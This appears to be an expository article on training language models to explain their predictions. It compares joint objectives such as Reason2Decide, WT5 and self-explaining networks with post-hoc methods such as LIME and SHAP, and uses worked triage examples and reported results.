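# Training AI models to explain their predictions: joint objectives compared with post-hoc explanation

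## Predictions, explanations and the two ways to obtain them

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to give people reasons for a machine-learning model's predictions. For example, a model that sorts patients by urgency usually returns only an answer, even though a wrong one can harm someone. Researchers can obtain a reason, called a rationale, in two ways. In post-hoc explanation, they train the model only to predict, then apply a separate method to the finished model. With a joint objective, they train one model to produce both the prediction and the rationale, and score it on both. A rationale can consist of written sentences or of marked words in the input. Researchers have tested ways of explaining predictions on many kinds of text, including film reviews, commonsense questions and nurses' notes.

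### A call about an earache

People in the Canadian province of Alberta can phone a nurse at Health Link 811. The nurse types a note, picks one of twelve recommendations, which run from home care to an ambulance, and records a reason. Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025), in *Reason2Decide*, used about 171,000 of these records to train a system that predicts the recommendation and writes the reason. One reason in their data concerns an earache. Here is an invented note to go with it:

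> An adult has had right ear pain for three days, rated 8 out of 10. Ibuprofen has brought little relief. The patient has no fever, discharge or swelling behind the ear.

The recommended level of care, also invented, is to see a doctor within four hours. The written reason is that severe ear pain needs a doctor's attention within hours if ibuprofen has not relieved it.

In the real earache case, the reason for the nurse's recommendation exists in three versions. The first is the nurse's own, a protocol line marked "yes" for earache with "MODERATE pain OR SEVERE pain inadequately treated per guideline advice". For the second, a language model turned that line into a grammatical sentence. For the third, Hasan and colleagues gave a language model the note and the nurse's recommendation and asked it to explain the choice. It wrote that persistent severe pain without fever or signs of infection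 "requires timely medical evaluation to prevent complications". This explanation reads better than the nurse's line, but it is a reconstruction, since the nurse's line concerns pain relief and doesn't mention fever.

### What training does

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For a note $x$, a triage model returns a probability for each of the twelve recommendations. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is, usually $-\log p(y^*\mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the recommendation the nurse chose. If the model gave that recommendation a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11; at 0.1 it is 2.30. The training program computes the loss over many notes and adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower it. This loss does not take reasons into account, so anything in the notes that correlates with the nurse's choice helps to lower it,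 whether or not it is medically relevant.

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one, and repeating. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it picked, so the same logarithmic loss can score both a recommendation and a paragraph of reasons. This makes joint training possible. The part of the training goal that scores the reasons is the explanation term. Without this term, an explanation has to come from outside the training.

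### Explaining a finished model

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, experiments on the model from outside. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. To explain the earache prediction, LIME makes thousands of damaged copies of the note, each with a random selection of words missing. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of "within four hours". Then it fits a simple linear model to the results, with one weight per word. Copies close to the original count for more, and only a limited number of words may receive a weight. Those weights are the explanation: "little relief" might get a large positive weight and "no fever" a small negative one. In symbols, LIME looks for

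$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model, $g$ a simple stand-in from a family $G$, $\mathcal{L}$ the error of $g$ in imitating $f$ on copies weighted by their closeness $\pi_x$ to the original, and $\Omega$ a penalty for complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high weights to words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples; 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy did not reveal this problem. However, a LIME explanation holds only near one input, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is strongly non-linear even there.

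SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treats the prediction as a payoff and divides it among the features of the input by a rule from game theory. Feature $i$ receives its average effect over every order in which one could add the features:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

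Here $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. Suppose the earache note had two features, severe pain and failed ibuprofen, and the probability of "within four hours" were 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with pain alone, 0.20 with failed ibuprofen alone and 0.80 with both. Severe pain adds 0.20 if it is added first and 0.60 if second, so its credit is the average, 0.40. Failed ibuprofen adds 0.10 or 0.50, so its credit is 0.30. The credits sum to 0.70, the rise from 0.10 to 0.80.

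Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley credits are the only additive division of a prediction that satisfies three conditions: the credits add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature never loses credit when its effect grows. Credits computed with LIME's usual weights may violate these conditions. Calculating Shapley credits exactly is slow because even thirty words have more than a billion subsets. Kernel SHAP therefore samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model, which amounts to LIME with weights taken from Shapley theory. *A pediatric emergency prediction model using natural language process* applies Shapley credits to the words of children's emergency records. A positive credit for "fever" means that the word moved the prediction towards "emergency".

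Single-word credits don't show how much of a prediction depends on words occurring together. In the earache example, 0.40 of the 0.70 comes from the two findings occurring together, and the rule splits that amount equally between them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that address this by scoring pairs of words or phrases.

A much simpler option with a language model is to ask it for an explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of reading-comprehension questions. A second language model had to predict how the first would answer another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of its original answer. Across three models, reasons requested after the answer raised exact-match accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points.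 Naming the sentence with the highest attribution score raised it by 10 to 17 points, while naming the top-scoring word or short phrase had almost no effect. Chain-of-thought, which is reasoning written out step by step before the answer, raised it by 18 to 24 points. However, much of that gain came from information about the passage rather than about the model. Reasoning written by the Llama model added 24 points for predicting Llama and still added 18, on average, for predicting the other two models.

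Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more encouraging about self-explanation. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, many of them medical, and randomized whether the answer or the explanation came first. Self-explanations closed 11 to 37% of the gap between observers' prediction accuracy and perfect accuracy. They helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some access to its own workings. But 5 to 15% of the self-explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction.

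Post-hoc explanation is attractive mostly for practical reasons. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the ability to run the model, so a hospital can explain a triage system that it bought and cannot retrain. The predictor doesn't change, so any accuracy tests it has passed still apply, and the same method can be used to compare two rival models. The computation is instead done when each prediction is explained. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds to explain a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees and about 10 minutes for one from an image network. Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025) write in *LLMs for Explainable AI* that a slight change to the input can alter the explanation considerably while the prediction stays the same, which is one of several reasons critics question whether such explanations should be trusted.

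### The order of reason and answer

Write $y$ for the recommendation and $r$ for the reason. A system that predicts and then explains computes

$$p(r,y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,p(r\mid x,y)$$

and a system that explains and then predicts computes

$$p(r,y\mid x)=p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r).$$

The two orders are equivalent as probability theory, because any joint distribution factors both ways. But the reason cannot affect a recommendation that the model has already generated. If the reason comes first, it can affect the recommendation but may not, because $p(y\mid x,r)$ still includes the note $x$ and the model may get the answer from the note alone. A stricter design, the pipeline, prevents this by using a second model that receives only the reason, so $p(y\mid r)$ replaces $p(y\mid x,r)$.

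Both outputs can also come from a shared state. The model condenses the note into one list of numbers, from which one component computes the recommendation and another writes the reason. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of this kind for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model's explanation component also receives the predicted label, so the design overlaps with predict-then-explain.

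The shared-state model scored 83.96% on the labels, against 84.01% for the same architecture without explanations. A pipeline that explained first scored lower, between 81.6 and 81.7%, but gave better explanations. The researchers marked the first 100 test cases themselves and judged 50 to 64% of the pipeline's explanations correct, depending on the variant, against 35% for the shared-state model (counted only where its label was right). Order is not the only cause of that difference, because Camburu and colleagues selected the shared-state model for label accuracy and the pipeline for the quality of its text, and the variant that reached 64% had an extra attention mechanism.

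Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, found an advantage for joint generation with a newer language model, T5. On a set of commonsense questions, a separate model could recover the correct answer from the rationale alone 62% of the time when the rationale came from a joint model, and 53% of the time when it came from a model that had never seen answers in training. The second model's task is harder because it has to support an answer without first predicting one. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) also predicts the label first, but uses separate models for label and rationale, on the hypothesis that a model can learn to predict a label from a few examples more easily than it can learn to produce a label and a rationale together.

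Whether a model predicts before it explains is a separate question from whether it is trained to do both, though the literature sometimes conflates the two. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) classifies predict-then-explain as post-hoc because the explanation depends on a label already chosen. Reason2Decide also predicts first, but it uses a single set of parameters trained on the losses for both tasks. Training on explanations can therefore change its predictions, whereas applying LIME to a model leaves that model's predictions unchanged.

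### Five properties of an explanation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. For example, two triage models might both recommend seeing a doctor within 24 hours and give the reason "severe pain that ibuprofen has not relieved". If deleting the pain score or the sentence about ibuprofen changes the first model's recommendation, the reason is faithful. If the second model keeps its recommendation after both deletions and changes it only when the word "right" is deleted, because of a quirk in its training data, the same reason is unfaithful.

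Nobody could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one by reading it, so Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgments of quality kept out of faithfulness tests. Tests change the input instead. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), on matching patients to clinical trials, proposes altering the conditions that an explanation names as decisive and counting how often the decision changes. Mayne and colleagues describe an explanation that failed when the input changed. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but when the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for degrees of faithfulness and consider a strict yes or no unproductive, because any explanation simplifies the computation behind it.

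Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Unrelieved pain is a plausible reason for urgency. "The note contains the word 'right'" is implausible, although it would be faithful for the second triage model. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, since a judge or doctor may act on it. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it but learn nothing about how the model works.

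An explanation is coherent when its steps follow from one another without contradiction. An example is "The pain is severe; ibuprofen has not helped; severe pain that treatment does not relieve needs a doctor within hours." "The pain is severe; the pain is mild enough to ignore; a doctor should look at it within hours" is incoherent because its first two steps contradict each other. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (2020) defines a formal version called local coherence, which requires that no sentence $e_i$ of the explanation entail the negation of another sentence $e_j$. This condition is easy to check by machine but rather weak. "Anyone with pain above 7 needs a doctor today; this caller's pain is 8; this caller does not need a doctor today" passes because the three sentences are contradictory only when taken together.

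Rationale-prediction consistency means that the explanation supports the answer the model gave. "Severe, unrelieved pain needs a doctor within hours" is consistent with the four-hour recommendation and inconsistent with home care. Hasan and colleagues report a real failure from a system they used for comparison, which wrote that an infant's gasping episodes required immediate evaluation but recommended a doctor within 24 hours. A consistent explanation can still be false. "The pain is mild" supports a recommendation of home care but misstates the note. *TRIAGE* (2026), on predicting medical risk, therefore grades consistency and medical correctness on separate five-point scales.

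Sufficiency means that someone can recover the answer from the explanation alone, with the note covered up. "Severe ear pain, not relieved by treatment, no sign of an emergency" points to a doctor within hours. "Ear pain that requires timely medical evaluation" does not: in the definitions that Hasan and colleagues use, the phrase "timely medical evaluation" occurs under a doctor within 24 hours, within 3 days and within 2 weeks. (For highlighted words, as Sun notes, sufficiency has a narrower meaning: the model keeps its prediction when it sees only those words.)

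How sufficient a rationale is depends a good deal on how annotators were asked to write it. Camburu and colleagues told theirs to make explanations self-contained, and a model recovered the label from the explanation alone 96.83% of the time. Even so, "a woman is a person" can explain both why "a person is in the park" follows from "a woman is in the park" and why "there is no person in the park" contradicts it. On the harder version of the commonsense questions, Wiegreffe and colleagues got 69% accuracy from human-written rationales alone and 81% from the rationales together with the questions. A pipeline whose second model never sees the question loses those 12 points even when its rationales are as good as the human ones.

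## Loss functions with an explanation term

Most joint objectives are a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the loss on the answer and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$, the explanation term, is the loss on the reason. Researchers choose the weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$ the model learns only to predict, and at $\alpha=0$ only to explain. For values in between, the training program computes how a small change in each parameter would affect each loss, then adjusts the parameter according to the weighted sum of the two effects. Suppose a larger value of some parameter makes the triage model respond more strongly to the sentence about ibuprofen. If this improves both the recommendation and the reason, training increases the parameter. If it improves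 the reason but worsens the recommendation, the direction of the change depends on $\alpha$ and on the sizes of the two effects.

Many papers instead write the total as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$. This is the same objective up to an overall scale, with $\lambda=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, so $\alpha=0.7$ corresponds to $\lambda\approx0.43$. Both notations leave open what the explanation term measures, and researchers have used it for quite different things since 2017.

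### Penalties on how a model uses its input

LIME could show that the newsgroup classifier relied on header words such as "Posting", but it could not repair the classifier. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the repair into the loss. Their explanation is the input gradient, which measures how much the model's output changes when one feature of the input changes slightly. An expert marks the features that should not matter, and the loss penalizes large gradients on them. A penalty of this kind has the form

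$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_j A_j\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

where $A_j$ is 1 if the expert has ruled out feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. With the header words marked, relying on "Posting" lowers the total loss only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. Ross and colleagues report that their models generalized much better when test conditions differed from training conditions. They also used the penalty without any annotations, to produce several classifiers with qualitatively different decision boundaries. A gradient covers only small changes, though, so a model with a small gradient on a feature may still react when that feature changes a lot.

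A year later, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, built the explanation into the architecture. Their model computes

$$f(x)=\theta(x)^{\top}h(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta(x)_i\,h(x)_i$$

where $h(x)$ is a short list of concepts and $\theta(x)$ gives each concept a weight. In an ordinary linear model the weights are the same for every input. Here a neural network computes new ones each time. For the earache note, the concepts might be pain severity, with a value of 0.8, and relief from ibuprofen, with a value of 0.1. If the weights are 0.9 and −0.5, the urgency score is 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67. The list of concepts and weights is the explanation, and since the model adds up exactly these products, the explanation is part of the computation. Anyone can remove a concept by setting its weight to zero.

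The formula alone guarantees very little, because a flexible network can produce weights that change sharply from one input to the next. Take a single input with $h(x)=x$ and $\theta(x)=x$, so that $f(x)=x^2$. At $x=3$ the reported weight is 3, but the output actually rises at a rate of 6. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a stability penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta=\big\|\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J^h_x(x)\big\|$$

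The first term is the true sensitivity of the output to the input. The second is what the sensitivity would be if the weights were constant, where $J^h_x$ describes how each concept changes with the input. In the example, the penalty is $|6-3|=3$. Training minimizes the prediction loss plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_\theta$. If the model must learn its own concepts, a further term measures how well the input can be reconstructed from them.

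Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining networks classified handwritten digits with 99.11% accuracy without a stability penalty and 98.7% with the largest penalty tested. On other data, there was a trade-off between stability and accuracy, although the penalty often raised accuracy, probably because it also discouraged overfitting. Slight noise in a digit image changed an ordinary network's predicted probability by no more than 0.0001 but considerably changed the post-hoc explanations. The self-explaining networks were much more stable than LIME, SHAP and the other methods tested. Their explanations rely on weights from a neural network but don't show why it produces those weights. The learned concepts also have no names, so the researchers had to look at the digits that most strongly activated one concept before they could guess that it represented diagonal strokes.

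### Rationales as training targets

Researchers can also train a model to explain its predictions in sentences that a nurse could read, rather than as a list of weights, by giving it examples of such explanations. For a human-written rationale $r^*$, the explanation term is the usual logarithmic loss, $-\log p(r^*\mid\cdot)$. Camburu and colleagues made this possible for natural language inference by collecting human-written explanations in e-SNLI. *WT5?!* (Narang, Raffel and colleagues, 2020) then applied the approach to T5, a language model that treats every task as turning one text into another. Such a model can output the answer and the explanation as a single string, so the ordinary token loss covers both. There is no $\alpha$ to set, because the number of tokens in each part determines its weight.

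The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, achieved the best results of its time on several benchmarks, and in many cases it matched people at both classifying and explaining. It could also learn from a limited number of explanations and transfer the skill to other tasks. But *WT5?!* describes the gain in interpretability as superficial, since the model may invent a reasonable-sounding explanation. This is possible because the loss compares the model's explanation with a person's explanation of their own answer, without taking into account the computation behind the model's answer.

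Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, tried to bring the computation back in. Their model reads a claim or question together with a document, marks some sentences as its explanation and predicts the answer. The basic objective is the sum of the prediction loss and a loss on the marked sentences, which it compares with sentences that human annotators chose. They then added terms for properties that an explanation should have. One hides random words in the input and penalizes changes in the sentence scores, because similar inputs should receive similar explanations. Another penalizes a gap between the model's confidence and the confidence that one would infer from the sentence scores. The term that they call faithfulness is a reward:

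$$R=N_{\text{selected}}-N_{\text{rest}}-\big|\text{share selected}-\lambda\big|$$

$N_{\text{selected}}$ counts the cases in which the model gives the same answer from the selected sentences alone, and $N_{\text{rest}}$ counts those in which it does so from the remaining sentences alone. The last part penalizes selections that are longer or shorter than a set share of the text. Selecting a sentence is a yes-or-no step without a gradient, so Atanasova and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes high-reward selections more probable.

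On a fact-checking dataset, this reward raised the share of answers that the selected sentences alone could reproduce from 85.1% to 97.4%. But the unselected sentences alone still reproduced 83.6%, compared with 85.1% before. One reason is that several passages in a document may settle the same claim. Another is that the basic model could often answer without the document, and sentences from a document cannot explain an answer that does not depend on it. Given only the claim, the model reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) of 75.6, compared with 89.3 when it also had the document.

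The added terms improved agreement with the human-chosen sentences by at most 1.3 points on the three datasets. When Atanasova and colleagues removed the human annotations from training, agreement on the fact-checking data fell from 93.9 to below 58, whichever terms they added. The terms can therefore supplement human annotations but do not replace them.

Human rationales are expensive, and Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, obtained theirs from a larger model. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. They showed PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for each training input. One of their illustrations asks how much more carpet a room of 11 by 15 feet needs if its owner already has 16 square feet. The rationale states that area is length times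 width, a fact that a small model might otherwise need many examples to pick up. A small T5 model then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

The small model produces either the label or the rationale, depending on a prefix added to the input. Other researchers had given the small model the rationale as an extra input, which requires the large model to write one for every new case. Hsieh and colleagues need the large model only during training. After training, the small model can return the label without writing a rationale, so the rationales help only through their effect on its parameters.

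On e-SNLI, a T5 model with 220 million parameters did better when trained with rationales on an eighth of the data than when trained with labels alone on all of it. Training with rationales needed 75% fewer examples to overtake label-only training on another inference dataset, 25% fewer on commonsense questions and 20% fewer on arithmetic problems. On one benchmark, a model with 770 million parameters outperformed PaLM itself after training on 80% of the data. However, these results concern only the labels. The model produces its label and its rationale in response to separate requests, and no term in the loss penalizes disagreement between them.

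### How Reason2Decide trains a triage model

Reason2Decide, which Hasan and colleagues published in its final form in May 2026, is meant to connect the two outputs. It uses one T5 model throughout and trains it in two stages. In the first, the model learns only to write rationales. It receives a note $x$ after the word "explain" and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stage 1}}=-\log P(r^*\mid \text{explain: }x)$$

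For the earache note, the target in the main experiments would be the text a language model wrote about timely medical evaluation. The prompt does not yet contain a recommendation. Hasan and colleagues reason that a model should learn the basics of explaining before it has to justify its own predictions.

The second stage trains both tasks together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=-\log P(y^*\mid \text{predict: }x)$$

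$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}=-\log P(r^*\mid \text{given label: }\tilde y,\ \text{explain: }x)$$

The total loss is again a weighted sum of the prediction and explanation losses, but the weight on prediction, $\alpha_t$, changes during training. It starts at 0, so the second stage begins by training only on explanation, much as the first stage ended. The weight rises steadily to 0.7 over the first 5% of the training steps and then stays there. The label $\tilde y$ in the explanation prompt is either the nurse's recommendation $y^*$ or the model's own prediction $\hat y$.

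Switching between these labels is a treatment for exposure bias, a mismatch between the conditions of training and those of use. If the prompt always contained the nurse's recommendation, the model would practise justifying only correct labels. In use, nobody supplies the correct label, and the model has to explain whatever it predicted. Suppose it wrongly predicts home care for the earache. The prompt then combines severe, unrelieved pain with home care, which is unlike anything in the training data, and the explanation may be poor as a result. Reason2Decide therefore inserts the model's own prediction with a probability $\pi_t$ that grows during training:

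$$\pi_t=\min\Big(0.9,\ \max\big(0,\ (t-w)/m\big)\Big)$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $w$ is 5% of all steps and $m$ is 60%. In a run of 10,000 steps, the labels in the explanation prompts are all nurses' recommendations until step 500. By step 3,500 half are the model's own predictions, and from step 5,900 nine out of ten are. Hasan and colleagues cap this share at 0.9 to keep the model's errors from compounding.

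A drawback of this treatment is that the target text stays the same whichever label the prompt contains. If the model predicts home care for the earache, it still learns to write that the patient needs timely medical evaluation. *Reason2Decide-C* (Hasan, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this flaw and tries to correct it. A model can lower its loss on such cases by ignoring the label and writing the reason from the note, which works against rationale-prediction consistency. The explanation loss also cannot correct the label directly, because the label enters the prompt as finished text. The two tasks influence each other only through the parameters they share.

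### Summed and averaged losses

Hasan and colleagues describe $\alpha=0.7$ as a slight bias towards prediction. Whether that is accurate depends on whether the program sums or averages the loss over the rationale's tokens, because a rationale is much longer than a label. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, for a loss of $-\ln 0.8=0.22$, and gives each of the rationale's 20 tokens a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51 per token. The rationale's loss is 10.2 if the program sums over the tokens and 0.51 if it averages.

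| Rationale loss | Label's contribution | Rationale's contribution | Rationale's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.16 | 0.3 × 10.2 = 3.06 | 95% |
| Averaged | 0.7 × 0.22 = 0.16 | 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.15 | 50% |

If the rationale's token losses are summed, they far outweigh the label loss, and $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.98 to balance the two. Longer rationales would also count for more than shorter ones. If the token losses are averaged, the label and rationale contribute almost equally. The gradients, which drive training, give a similar result. The size of the gradient on the raw score of a correct token is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the weighted values are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the label and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for the averaged rationale.

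The equations in Reason2Decide use the log-probability of the whole rationale, which is a sum over its tokens, but the training code probably averages over them instead. Hasan and colleagues used Hugging Face's Transformers library. According to a forum answer, *What is loss function for T5*, the library's T5 code passes all the target tokens to one cross-entropy function. That function averages by default, according to the documentation of PyTorch, the underlying framework. The training code could override this default, and Hasan and colleagues don't specify whether it does.

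If the program averages the loss over tokens, it probably does so for labels too, because T5 writes a recommendation such as "Go to ED Now" as several tokens. A five-token label with a total probability of 0.8 would have an average loss of only 0.045. Its contribution of 0.03 would be about a fifth of the rationale's, so the slight bias towards prediction would become a strong bias towards explanation. A value of $\alpha$ from one paper therefore means little in another system, and experiments that vary $\alpha$ within one system are more informative.

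### Results of Reason2Decide

Besides the triage records, Hasan and colleagues used two sets of biomedical questions. PubMedQA contains questions about research abstracts, answered yes, no or maybe. It supplied 70,000 training examples, mostly with automatically generated labels, and its long answers served as rationales. BioASQ supplied 1,209 yes-or-no questions for training and 82 for testing, and a language model summarized the source passages to make the rationales.

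The comparison models were T5 models trained on labels alone, T5 models trained with Distilling Step-by-Step, and larger language models not trained on the task. Hasan and colleagues ran each trained model three times. Their main measure is macro F1, which averages the scores for each class, so the rarest triage recommendation, with 239 training cases, counts as much as the most common one, with 33,633. For Distilling Step-by-Step, the table shows the better result of two versions that differ in how Hasan and colleagues chose the final model.

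| Dataset | T5 parameters | Labels only | Distilling Step-by-Step | Reason2Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 77 million | 52.7 | 52.7 | 55.9 |
| Triage | 250 million | 57.1 | 54.5 | 59.9 |
| Triage | 800 million | 56.9 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| PubMedQA | 77 million | 52.2 | 53.6 | 55.0 |
| PubMedQA | 250 million | 57.3 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| PubMedQA | 800 million | 59.6 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| BioASQ | 77 million | 64.8 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
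| BioASQ | 250 million | 53.7 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| BioASQ | 800 million | 66.8 | 65.7 | 66.6 |

The triage results are the most convincing. Reason2Decide leads at every model size. It beats training on labels alone by about 3 points for the two smaller models and by 3.7 points for the largest, though the 3.7-point figure is uncertain because the label-only runs varied widely (standard deviation 7.2). On PubMedQA, the advantage shrinks to less than a point for the larger models. The BioASQ test is too small to support fine distinctions, since one question changes accuracy by 1.2 points.

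The larger language models did badly on triage, where the best of them, Qwen-3-32B, reached a macro F1 of 28.0. It had seen only the names of the twelve recommendations, while the T5 models had learned from up to 171,000 decisions by nurses, so the gap reflects the value of those records much more than that of rationales. On BioASQ, a medical language model with 8 billion parameters reached 79.1 without training on the task and beat every T5 model.

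Hasan and colleagues also trained the 250-million-parameter triage model with parts of the method removed. Without the rationale-only first stage, macro F1 fell from 59.9 to 58.3. When the explanation prompts always contained the nurse's label, it fell to 57.3, almost the same as training on labels alone. This is a little odd, because using the model's own labels is meant to improve explanations, and the explanation scores hardly changed. On BioASQ, the same change did not affect macro F1.

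Another test varied the source of the rationales in the second stage. Using 12% of the triage data, the smallest model scored 50.1 with rationales from a language model, 50.8 with the nurses' own and 51.1 with the nurses' reasons rewritten as sentences. Training on labels alone gave 48.8. Hasan and colleagues conclude that synthetic rationales can replace costly human ones in the first stage. But all three versions used synthetic rationales in that stage, so the experiment did not test whether nurses' reasons would have worked better there.

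The evidence about the explanations themselves is weaker. It rests on text overlap and an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The overlap measures are BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference rationale, and BERTScore, which compares word meanings numerically. On triage, Reason2Decide beat Distilling Step-by-Step on both measures at every model size. At the middle size, for example, its BLEU was 22.7 against 20.9. But a rationale can share most of its words with the reference and still support the wrong recommendation.

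The judge, Qwen-3-8B, graded 2,000 triage cases on three five-point scales. The "correctness" scale measures how consistent the rationale is with the prediction. Reason2Decide scored between 4.26 and 4.43 on it, and the best version of Distilling Step-by-Step scored between 4.02 and 4.19. The judge received the rationale, the predicted recommendation and definitions of the recommendations, but not the patient's note, so a wrong recommendation with a matching rationale could receive full marks. On overlap with the reference rationale, Reason2Decide scored only 2.58 to 2.63, between "almost no overlap" and "some but not most". The same Qwen model had also written the reference rationales for the triage data, and it may give higher scores to text in its own style.

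Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that no nurse or physician rated the explanations, and they call human verification essential in medicine. They chose the final version of each model by its macro F1 on the labels, without considering the quality of its explanations.

### A separate classification head

Reason2Decide writes its recommendation as text without giving a probability, which a doctor may want for a question such as whether a patient will die within 30 days. The usual solution is to add a classification head, a small network that converts the language model's internal state into a probability, and to train both the head and the language model on the labels. Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSGen*, found that this training destroys the model's ability to explain. After the 11th pass through the data, a language model with 8 billion parameters produced almost nothing but meaningless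 strings of syllables. Its text had agreed less and less with its classifications since the start of training.

CLSGen keeps the classification head and trains the text output alongside it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

The first term is the loss on a text containing an explanation followed by a label, and the second is the loss on the head's probability. Yoon and colleagues add them without weights. To make the explanations, they had another language model answer each training case up to five times and kept the first explanation that led to the correct label. If all five attempts failed, they dropped the case. They point out that this may remove useful examples of rare outcomes, but also cases that nobody could predict, such as a stable patient who dies in a car crash on the way home.

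The test measure was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. CLSGen scored 0.859 for predicting death within 30 days of leaving hospital, and a much simpler network that learned only from labels scored 0.858. For death within 90 days, the scores were 0.857 and 0.836. When checking claims against clinical abstracts, CLSGen scored 0.946, compared with 0.938 for the untrained language model with a majority vote over ten answers. Yoon and colleagues did not compare CLSGen with the same language model trained only for classification, so the results don't show whether the explanation term helped or hurt accuracy.

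CLSGen gives two answers, one from the head and one in the text, and they can differ. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 for both mortality tasks and 0.87 for the clinical claims. The explanations nearly always supported the label in the text. An LLM judge that read only the explanation inferred a different label in at most 0.2% of the mortality cases and 4.8% of the claims. A doctor who relies on the head's probability may therefore receive a coherent explanation of the opposite answer. The head computes its probability before the model writes the explanation, as in other predict-then-explain systems.

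### Explanation requirements as constraints

Any weighted sum lets a model trade explanation against accuracy at a fixed rate. With $\lambda=0.43$, a drop of 0.10 in the prediction loss makes up for any rise in the explanation loss of less than 0.23. Constrained training sets a limit instead:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad E(w)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters and $E$ measures how far the explanations depart from a requirement, such as the average credit that a newsgroup classifier gives to header words. The requirement adds no penalty while $E$ is below $\varepsilon$, but a model with $E$ above $\varepsilon$ is unacceptable however accurate it is.

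A standard way to solve such a problem is to minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}+\mu\,(E-\varepsilon)$ while adjusting the multiplier $\mu$, which cannot fall below zero. After each parameter update, the program measures $E$ and raises $\mu$ if $E$ exceeds the limit $\varepsilon$, or lowers it otherwise. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, $E$ is 0.20 and the program adds $2(E-\varepsilon)$ to $\mu$, then $\mu$ rises from 1.0 to 1.3. If $E$ then drops to 0.02, $\mu$ falls to 1.24. The researcher therefore chooses the limit rather than the weight on the explanation, which is determined during training.

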